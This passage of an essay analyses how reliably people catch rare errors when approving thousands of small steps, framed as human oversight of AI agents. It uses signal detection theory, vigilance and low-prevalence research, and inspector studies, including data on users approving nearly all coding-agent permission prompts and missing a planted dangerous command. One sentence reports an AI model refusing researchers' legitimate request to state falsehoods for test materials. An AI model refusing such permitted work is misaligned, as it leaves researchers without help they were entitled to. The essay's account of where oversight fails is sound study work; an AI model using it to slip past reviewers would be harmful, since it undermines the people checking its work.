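# How reliably people check very large numbers of small items

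## What human checkers can get wrong and how it is measured

Step-by-step human approval is one way to keep people in charge of an AI system's work. The system produces something long, such as a software project or a set of accounts, and a person approves or rejects each of the thousands of small steps that make it up. A small step is easier to judge than a whole project, but the person will sometimes approve a bad one. Over thousands of steps, even a low rate of such mistakes can leave many errors in the finished work.

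Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably. They propose studying it with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that researchers also use to study factory inspectors and radiologists. Researchers must define an error before they can count errors. This is easy for a wrong sum, but Langer and colleagues point out that identifying an unfair decision requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

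### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Rejecting a bad item is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Rejecting a sound item is a false alarm. Psychologists confusingly call approving a sound item a "correct rejection", because the checker rejects the idea that a fault is present.

The hit rate is the share of bad items that a checker catches. The miss rate is the share of bad items that get through, so it equals one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly rejects. Prevalence is the share of all items that are bad. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, while psychologists use the same word for something else, described below.)

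Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound items | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All items | about 58 | about 942 | 1,000 |

A 20% miss rate is a fair assumption. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks, and rates as low as one in a thousand only for very simple accept-or-reject decisions.

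Only 8 of the roughly 58 rejections are correct, or about one in seven. People whose work is returned may well find this checker fussy and usually mistaken, even though the checker has stopped 80% of the bad items.

The example checker approves about 94% of the items, but no one can calculate the miss rate from that figure. A perfect checker would approve 99%. A checker who rubber-stamped the items, approving them without examining them, would approve 100%, only one percentage point more, and miss every bad item. Someone who rejected 58 items at random would also approve about 94%, but would catch fewer than one of the ten bad items on average. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the rubber-stamper decides correctly on 99% of the items and the example checker on only about 95%.

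Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve or deny one action before it runs. The company took this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, but granted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the approval rate much weaker evidence of habit, because if 3% of the prompts were bad, users who caught every one of them would also approve 97%.

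Better evidence came from a test with 1,053 paid testers, whose results the software developer Simon Willison quoted in 2026. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%.

### Separating skill from readiness to reject

A checker can lower the miss rate simply by rejecting more items. Signal detection theory therefore measures separately how well the checker can tell bad items from sound ones and how much evidence the checker requires before rejecting an item.

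The theory supposes that every item leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion. Bad items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound items look worse than some bad ones. The checker rejects whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion, the decision threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, with H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

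d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The position is the point with that proportion of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 5% becomes about −1.64.

The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity. It is the distance between the average bad item and the average sound one, and a d′ of zero means the checker cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the decision threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive if the checker leans towards approval and negative if the checker leans towards rejection. For the example checker, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.64), or 0.4.

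Holding d′ fixed and moving only the threshold changes the results a great deal:

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bad items missed, of 10 | Sound items rejected, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | 1 | 106 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 2 | 50 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 1.2% | 4 | 12 | 98% |
| 1.85 | 27% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 99.6% |

All four rows describe a person of the same ability. Going down the table, the approval rate gets closer to the perfect checker's 99%, but misses increase.

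Where should the threshold be? Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the two formulas to people checking AI-assisted work and give the standard rule for the best setting. The checker should reject an item when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad item as from a sound one, where

β* = (share of sound items ÷ share of bad items) × (stakes on a sound item ÷ stakes on a bad item)

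and the stakes are the value of deciding correctly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. With 10 bad items in 1,000, the first ratio is 99. If the stakes are equal, the best threshold for the example checker falls at about c = 1.85, the last row of the table, where 7 of the 10 bad items get through. This checker need not be lazy. Any other threshold would produce more mistakes in total. For the original 80% hit rate to be the best choice, the stakes on a bad item have to be about 36 times those on a sound one.

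Checkers miss a larger share of bad items when those items become rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and the rule gives one reason to expect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a shift in threshold. Peh and colleagues also use the rule to define over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. The opposite fault is reflexive suspicion, where the threshold is too strict.

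The right remedy depends on which of the two measures has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later traced part of the disagreement to differing thresholds. Radiologists then learned to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one, which would make little sense if eyesight were the only problem. Studies of people working with AI often report accuracy and agreement with the AI's output, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that neither figure shows whether the system's design has shifted users' thresholds.

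Discrimination is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for good and bad items. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful, and researchers need graded ratings to test it, not just approve-or-reject decisions. Small samples can also make z infinite, as when a checker catches 10 errors out of 10. A common correction is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of bad items, giving 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, and to adjust the false alarms and good items in the same way.

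### Three reasons for a miss

Neither d′ nor c shows why a checker missed a particular error. The checker may not have looked at it, may have looked but not noticed it, or may have noticed it and wrongly judged it to be correct.

Kundel and Nodine, two radiology researchers, distinguished search, recognition and decision errors by tracking the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. They counted a missed nodule as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on it, a recognition error if the gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if the gaze rested there longer. Search accounted for about 30% of the errors, recognition for 25% and decision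 for 45%. These shares vary across studies. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) gives the traditional view, drawn from work on bone, breast and lung images, that the three are about equally common.

The line between recognition and decision is the least reliable part of the scheme. Other researchers have put the cut-off at 1,000 milliseconds, and Brunyé and colleagues object that a radiologist who gazes at a feature for a long time may have recognised it or may still be puzzled by it. Researchers can more easily establish whether someone looked at all.

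Industrial researchers mostly divide inspection more coarsely, into search and decision. See and colleagues report that a model combining the two predicted hits and false alarms well across 11 data sets. They consider search the part of inspection most likely to go wrong, whereas Kundel and Nodine's radiologists failed more often after they had looked. Which part fails more often presumably depends on the material.

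Checking code depends less on eyesight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, one that passed the tests supplied with the task. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

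Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have exposed it. They relied on the supplied tests alone in 6 of these, made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work, in 23, and tested for some other plausible fault in 5. In 5 other failures, their own test showed the defect but they did not realise it, and in the remaining 4 they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Nearly all the participants who failed had therefore done some checking, but most had not looked in the right place. Pointing them to the untested requirement might have helped, though it would have done less for those who already had the wrong result in front of them.

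### What each kind of study can measure

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many bad items there were, so researchers usually put known bad items, called planted errors, among the others. If they also know that the remaining items are sound, they can count false alarms and calculate d′. The Claude Code figures that Willison quoted show that most testers approved a dangerous command. They don't include a false alarm rate for the same testers, so we can't tell whether those who approved it failed to recognise the danger or had a very high threshold for refusing anything.

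Peh and colleagues are designing a test of how well people work with AI. They place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and score people on both, because a test that counted only the errors caught would reward people for being suspicious of everything. When they instructed the AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused in all five attempts, so a program now inserts the errors after the model replies.

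A miss rate measured with planted errors depends on which errors are planted. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of tasks would have produced a different headline figure. Planting can also make bad items far more common than they are in real checking work.

Workplace records, by contrast, cover real items checked under real working conditions, but they usually contain only approvals, comments and time spent, and nobody knows which of the approved items were bad. Some escaped errors, meaning errors that a check missed, come to light later through a failure or a complaint, and these give a minimum count. An employer could have experts re-examine a sample of approved items, but when bad items are rare the sample has to be large. In the worked example, 2 of the 942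 approved items are bad, and a sample of 100 would include neither about four times in five. Even for the rubber-stamper, who approved all 10 bad items, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in three.

Time spent is an uncertain substitute for measuring whether checkers catch defects. Participants in the coding study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so it does not prove that slower checkers see more. After the researchers allowed for the length of the task, the amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish successes from failures. Participants' confidence did not distinguish them either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

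## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare errors

Anyone who approves thousands of small items must work for hours, and nearly all of the items are sound. Psychologists have mostly studied these two difficulties separately. In experiments on long watches, they track the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection over the course of a monitoring task. In experiments on rare targets, they vary the prevalence, or how often targets appear, and compare miss rates. Reporting a target in either kind of experiment corresponds to rejecting an item, so d′ and c have the same meanings as in the previous section.

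### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press, the operators were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but they still missed more signals the longer they watched.

Mackworth built a simpler version of the job. Observers watched a six-inch pointer (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*) move round like a clock hand in regular steps, and had to report the occasional double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the double jumps at about 12 per half-hour. At one step a second, that is fewer than 1% of the movements, so the task combined a long watch with a rare signal.

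The observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that later experimenters found the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A telephone call in mid-watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

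This curve averages the results of many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual records rarely follow it and that some studies find no decline. An employer therefore can't use it to decide when a particular checker should stop.

The decline is steeper when signals are faint or events come quickly. People did worse with a faster stream of events even when experimenters kept the proportion of signals the same. People also detect fewer signals overall when the signals are brief, or when they cannot predict when or where the next one will appear.

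The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but detection was far from perfect throughout. A checker whose performance holds steady over a long session may therefore have been missing many errors from the start.

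### Overload and underload

Some psychologists think watching wears people out. On this overload account, telling signals from non-signals uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. Others think watching is too dull to hold people's attention. On this underload account, monotony leads people to shift their attention from the task to their own thoughts.

There is evidence for both accounts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks or sleep deprivation produced a larger decrement, as overload theorists would expect. They also cite studies in which people did better once the task became more varied or engaging, and reported more off-task thoughts as the task went on, which fits the underload account. Early versions of the underload account blamed low arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*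 notes that this could not explain why people find these supposedly undemanding tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions, based on mind wandering, explain this better.

A natural compromise is that people do best under a moderate mental load. One experiment found a pronounced decline in performance over time under both low and high loads and none under an intermediate load, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate. Other theorists think people keep their full mental capacity throughout the task. In their view, people continually weigh the task, mostly unconsciously, against whatever else they could be doing, and it gradually comes to seem less worthwhile than the alternatives.

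If overload causes the decrement, a checker needs lighter work or a rest, but if boredom causes it, harder work might help. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still describes the cause as a central open question after more than 75 years of research.

### Lost skill, a stricter threshold or a lapse

Psychologists have also disagreed about what the decline consists of. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or may now want more evidence before reporting one.

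Two papers published in 1963 disagreed about whether d′ falls during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that d′ stayed the same and that their watchers had adopted a stricter threshold. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate remark that Broadbent and Gregory's watchers had not shown a fall in detections, which makes the study an odd choice for explaining that fall. But Broadbent and Gregory ran further experiments in 1965, asking watchers for a yes or no and a level of confidence after every flash of light, and again found no drop in d′.

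Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile the two in 1979. In one task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. In the other, they heard a tone every time and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that people became stricter about what they reported. Discrimination fell only when people had to rely on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate.

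In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found results that contradicted this rule. Discrimination fell in the great majority of conditions, including many with slow events or no memory load. The average fall was 0.71 on a standardised scale, which is fairly large.

More recent critics doubt how much of that fall is real. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ and the threshold reliably. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, for example, participants detected 64% of targets with a false alarm rate of only 1.1%.

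This can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a watcher has a constant d′ of 3 and judges 100 sound items in each half of a session. Between the halves the threshold c rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so the hit rate falls from 69% to 54% and the false alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.2%. With only 100 sound items per half, the most likely result is no false alarms in either half. The usual correction for a count of zero then gives both halves the same false alarm rate, about 0.5%. The calculated d′ therefore drops from about 3.1 to 2.7, although the true d′ stayed at 3.

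Lapses of attention cause a similar confusion. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that watchers sometimes stop attending to the display. Suppose the example checker from the previous section, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, daydreams for a quarter of the time and approves every item that passes meanwhile. The recorded rates fall to 60% and 3.75%, so d′ falls from 2.5 to about 2.0 and c rises from 0.4 to about 0.76. An analyst would conclude that the checker had become less able and more inclined to approve, although neither had changed during the time spent looking.

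Researchers can partly separate the three causes by varying how easy the signals are to see, because an inattentive person will miss even the obvious ones. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first study to use this approach found all three: a stricter threshold, poorer discrimination and more lapses. In later studies, only the threshold and the lapses robustly predicted the decrement.

I would not write off lost discrimination yet, though.

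In the second experiment of *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Between the first block and the last, their discrimination fell by about 1.1 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.4 with periodic feedback. Items appeared every 1.2 seconds, the kind of fast stream in which Parasuraman expected a genuine loss of discrimination, so the result may be weak evidence about slower work.

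People may also have a sensible reason to set stricter thresholds as a watch goes on. They do not know at the start how rare the signals will be, and they come to expect fewer as they find out. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore come from learning the prevalence. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect of rarity by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds and varying how often one disk was slightly too large, from 2% to 36% of the time. People made fewer hits and fewer false alarms when the large disk was rarer.

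### Searching for rare targets

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, but an X-ray stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity still matters when people can look for as long as they like. Participants who were not professional screeners searched for tools among cluttered, overlapping objects, like those in an airport X-ray of a bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. False alarms were less common when tools were rare.

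Wolfe and Van Wert later explained this low-prevalence effect with two thresholds. The first is the amount of evidence a searcher wants before calling an object a target, which is the decision threshold of the previous section. The second is the point at which the searcher gives up and declares the image clear. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. A searcher can therefore miss a tool by looking at it and letting it pass, or by stopping before reaching it. When nearly every image contained a target, the first threshold moved the other way, and people missed fewer targets but made more false alarms.

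As the table of thresholds in the previous section showed, a shift in the decision threshold alone can make a checker miss many more bad items. With sensitivity (d′) fixed at 2.5, raising the threshold (c) from 0 to 0.75 cuts the hit rate from 89% to 69% and the false alarm rate from 11% to 2%. The checker lets through about three times as many bad items, even though total mistakes fall sharply when few items are bad.

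If discrimination did not change in the 2005 experiment, a rise in c of about 0.95 would account for the extra misses. For the same drop in prevalence, the rule for the best threshold gives a rise of about 1.85, assuming a d′ of 2.5 and that misses and false alarms matter equally. On these figures, people adjust to rarity less than they would if they only wanted to minimise mistakes.

Some of the evidence for early quitting comes from eye tracking. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches, in which the searcher never looked at the target. Other evidence comes from comparing people. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 items, the rest misshapen Ls. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate averaged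 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who spent longer on displays without a T did much better at finding rare Ts, with a correlation of 0.79.

Employers may not be able to fix the problem by making everyone slow down, because a forced delay does not help someone who has already given up searching. Kunar and colleagues list forced delays among the remedies that did little, although Caruso and colleagues read some of the same work as showing that delays can reduce the shift in threshold.

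*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people recruited online each searched 1,420 displays for a T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and those searching for rare targets reported more wandering on the displays that contained one. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

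Dewis and colleagues, with good reason, do not claim that mind wandering fully explains the low-prevalence effect. In their experiment, mind wandering increased both misses and false alarms, so discrimination was poorer. If it were the main cause of the effect, discrimination should generally be worse when targets are rare, but the pooled evidence does not show that.

### The pooled evidence

That evidence comes from a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a condition in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target against one in which 1% to 30% did. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two conditions in standard deviations.

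| | Change when targets were rare (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 1.80 stricter | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Discrimination | 0.13 lower, not significant | 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher |

A shift of 1.80 is very large by the standards of psychology, but it is not a change of 1.80 in c, and converting it into a miss rate requires knowing how much participants varied. The shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point that prevalence fell.

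Feedback was the other influence that stood out. When participants learned after every display whether they had been right, the shift was larger by about 0.97, with a wide confidence interval of 0.08 to 1.86. This is probably because people searching for rare targets are mostly told that nothing was there, and so learn to expect nothing. Summaries given after a block of displays made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

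False feedback can shift the threshold the other way. Kunar and colleagues showed untrained participants 500 mammograms, 20 of them with a cancer added. After each block, they told some participants that they were missing around 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants went on to miss fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with a cancer from those without.

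The effect of rarity did not differ significantly between professionals and novices on either measure. The pooled studies therefore give no sign that training protects people from the shift, although a modest difference could have gone undetected. Professionals may still be better at finding targets overall.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the likelier explanation. Even if they are wrong, a great many studies would have to be missing for an effect of this size to disappear.

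### When people widen their idea of "bad"

Rarity can also make people stricter. When people pick out blue dots from a series that shades gradually from blue to purple, they may start to call some of the purplish dots blue if clearly blue ones become scarce. Levari and colleagues described this in 2018 as prevalence-induced concept change. For a checker, it means that the threshold for rejecting an item falls as bad items become rare, so false alarms rise, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

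Which effect appears seems to depend largely on whether people get feedback. In 2021 Lyu and colleagues gave people the same kind of sorting task with and without it. People widened the rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it, as in the search experiments, when they did. One possible explanation is that people who keep answering "no" and never hear whether they were right begin to doubt their idea of the target.

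Concept change appears most clearly when people sort items one at a time along a continuous scale and must judge where the boundary lies. In more practical tasks, removing feedback tends to weaken the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Song and Wolfe found this with road hazards in 2024, as did Lyu and colleagues in 2025 with experts and novices identifying cancerous blood cells. When people search for a definite object, the low-prevalence effect can persist without any feedback, as it did in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues.

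People who approve work step by step rarely find out right away whether an approval was right, so the laboratory experiments that gave feedback after every item may exaggerate how lenient such checkers become. When they judge matters of degree, such as whether a function is too complicated or an argument too loosely worded, these checkers might even become stricter as the work improves. They could then reject more and more harmless items and still miss a definite error.

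### Applying the results to code and arguments

Of the two effects, the vigilance decrement is less certain to carry over outside the laboratory. In most laboratory watches, the signals vanish within moments and the experimenter sets the pace. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent, reviewing the field in the 1970s, concluded that detection does not decline if the signals stay in view. Code stays on the screen, and its reader can usually choose the pace, which Hemmerich and colleagues say can also help. Mackworth's half-hour is therefore a poor guide to how long someone can review code, though it may apply to a person watching an AI agent's actions scroll past.

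Searches for rare targets resemble code review more closely, because the image stays on screen until the participant decides. But the participants knew exactly what they were looking for, while a reviewer rarely knows what form a defect will take. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most failures came from never running a check that could have exposed the defect. None of these search experiments measured stopping after a few routine tests, although it looks rather like giving up a search early.

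Few of the experiments involved anything like reading. Only 39 of the 138 conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis used letters, digits or other symbols, and in one such task people had to spot a zero among blurred digits. Following an argument takes understanding as well as attention, so a reader can look at a false step for a long time without seeing what is wrong with it.

Most participants were students or other volunteers, largely for practical reasons. An experiment on rare targets needs thousands of items, and according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a radiologist may read that many cases in a year but could not do so in an afternoon. Rarity affected professionals and novices similarly, so the reliance on volunteers is probably a smaller problem than the choice of task.

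It is harder to judge how much it matters that missing a target in an experiment harms nobody. Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results largely from making people keep watch in a laboratory. Motivation makes some difference. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained participants missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, and in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, although prevalence had a stronger influence. Radiologists reading real mammograms have also shown no vigilance decrement. However, performance did decline among wartime radar operators, who had a great deal at stake, and similar declines have appeared in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance.

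Very rare errors are also hard to study in the laboratory. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and none went below 1%. If one step in 1,000 is bad, a participant would have to judge about 20,000 steps to see 20 bad ones. Researchers can plant extra errors, as they did in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* to improve detection, but this makes bad items less rare.

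## Professional inspectors tested with known defects

Airlines, weapons plants and government agencies have tested working inspectors on items whose defects the testers already knew. These tests use realistic objects and people with years of practice, which most laboratory experiments lack. But nearly all measure how well people find physical faults. Spreadsheet-checking tests come closer to measuring how well people check reasoning, although the participants were students.

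### Where the usual figures come from

See and colleagues take their typical error rate of 20% to 30% from a 1975 book on quality control edited by Colin Drury and J. G. Fox. Its chapters are by different researchers and cover different kinds of inspection, so the figure is best read as a summary of varied work. "Error rate" could mean missed defects alone or all wrong decisions, but inspectors usually miss defects much more often than they reject good items, so it is reasonable to read the figure as a miss rate. It is only a rough middle value, as miss rates in the tests below range from 15% to more than 80%.

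See and colleagues attribute the floor of one error in a thousand to the 1983 edition of a handbook for engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. In an earlier draft, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), Swain and Guttmann explain how they arrived at such numbers. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects, and drew on their own experience of weapons production.

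| Type of check | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check of someone's work, without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 1% |

Swain and Guttmann thought the true value for a routine check with a checklist could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

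None of these estimates is close to one in a thousand. The draft gives that rate for simpler slips, such as forgetting to carry out a single spoken instruction. This floor is probably best understood as an expert judgment about the easiest decisions people make, and it should not be expected of anyone who has to read and understand each item.

Two of the draft's other estimates bear more directly on step-by-step approval. Swain and Guttmann put the miss rate at 1% for people who look at each item and tick it off before moving on, and at 10% for those who look at several items and then tick them all. They guessed that people misuse checklists in this way half the time, which some reviewers of the draft thought too optimistic. They also estimated that in 90% of cases where staff had not followed an instruction, the supervisor would wrongly believe they had. Supervisors seldom check because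 staff so rarely forget a single instruction.

### Parts for nuclear weapons

Judi See, who led the 2017 review, ran one of the larger tests of professionals at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops parts for American nuclear weapons. Her 2015 paper, *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, reports that 82 inspectors from the weapons plants and laboratories examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones.

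See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), a set of slides she presented while the experiment was still running, describes the task. Inspectors examined small foil tabs from components that affect both the detonation and the safety of a weapon. They looked for creases, tears, misplaced stake marks, fingerprints and similar faults. Some of these called for judgment, because a small fold in the foil was acceptable and a larger one was not. Everyone recruited had inspected parts regularly for at least a year. They trained until they reached 90% accuracy and then spent about a minute on each tab.

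They were less accurate than that in the test. They judged 85% of bad parts and 65% of good parts correctly, so their overall accuracy must be between 65% and 85%, whatever the mix of parts.

The formulas from the first section show how much of the hit rate came from skill:

d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.35) = 1.04 + 0.39 ≈ 1.4

c = −½(1.04 − 0.39) ≈ −0.33

The inspectors leaned towards rejection, and they were much less able than the first section's example checker, whose d′ was 2.5. If See's inspectors had moved their threshold without any change in ability, they would have obtained roughly these results:

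| Good parts rejected | Bad parts caught |
|---|---|
| 35% (as measured) | 85% |
| 24% | 76% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 1% | 18% |

So if an employer told these inspectors to stop scrapping good parts, they might miss more than half of the bad ones. See similarly notes that the hit rate was not vastly better than an industry average of 80% and came with an unusually high scrap rate. Having inspectors recheck doubtful parts was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

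The inspectors' caution may have been sensible. If one part in 100 at work was bad, the rule for the best threshold would justify using the same threshold there as in the test, provided the stakes on a bad part were about 157 times those on a good one. That could be reasonable for a nuclear weapon. It would be intolerable for ordinary work, because in 1,000 items with 10 bad ones, the inspectors would catch 8 or 9 of the bad ones and reject about 346 good ones.

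The d′ of 1.4 is approximate. Pooling data from inspectors with different thresholds tends to make discrimination look worse than it is for a typical individual. Drury and Dempsey, in *Human Factors and Ergonomics Audits*, also object to applying signal detection theory to a whole inspection, because doing so combines search errors with decision errors.

### Cracks in a Boeing 737

The *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), commissioned by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a test of aircraft inspectors that separated those two kinds of miss. Twelve inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten jobs in a hangar in Albuquerque, mostly on a real Boeing 737. Two of the jobs had a known number of defects.

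| Task | Known defects | Found by each inspector | Average hit rate | False alarms per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks beside rivets on test panels | 117 | 22 to 77 | 46% | 2 to 40, at 382 sound sites |
| Cracked tie-clips (fittings inside the top of the fuselage) | 24 | 12 to 21 | 70% | 1 to 12, among 74 sound clips |

The average for the panels is slightly too low because one inspector mostly marked cracked rivets without recording each crack. Only eleven inspectors inspected the tie-clips.

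The researchers filmed the inspectors working on the panels. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or their head for another view, the researchers counted the rivet as found and whatever followed as a decision. Inspectors stopped at only 44% to 69% of the places with a visible crack. Nine of the eleven inspectors with usable recordings recognised at least 73% of the cracks they stopped at. Two of them made no wrong decisions in the footage but still missed about half of the cracks. They had passed over those rivets without a second look, so more training in what a crack looks like would not have helped them much.

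One inspector, by contrast, recognised fewer than half of the cracks he stopped at on the panels but found 12 of 13 obvious flaws on the aircraft. The FAA's researchers suspected that the cracks in the panels did not look the way he expected.

Inspectors with similar hit rates could also differ greatly in false alarms. One found 73 of the 117 cracks and raised 40 false alarms, while another found 69 and raised 2. False alarms were less serious here than at a weapons plant, because inspectors who reported a crack often meant only that they wanted someone to test the spot with an instrument.

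Finding one defect could also stop inspectors from looking for others. All twelve inspectors reported a crack that had severed part of the aircraft's frame. Only three reported a clearly visible crack, about three-quarters of an inch long, roughly five inches above it. Some of the others may have seen it and not reported it because the repair would replace the whole frame anyway. One inspector gave that reason for moving on. This is safe only if the inspector has guessed the repair correctly. In another case, an inspector intent on finding a crack he knew from experience fetched a magnifying glass to look for it and missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches away.

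Experience as an inspector gave only a modest advantage. In a companion experiment on the same kind of panels, 12 qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45%.

The FAA's researchers did not treat these results as evidence that aircraft were unsafe. Many of the cracks were smaller than those that airlines' inspection schedules rely on inspectors to find. All but one of the inspectors could find 90% of panel cracks once the cracks were between 0.16 and 0.36 inches long. Airlines can plan around a known weakness like this, but a step in a long task that gets only one approval has no such margin unless someone checks the work again later.

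### Undercover tests at airports

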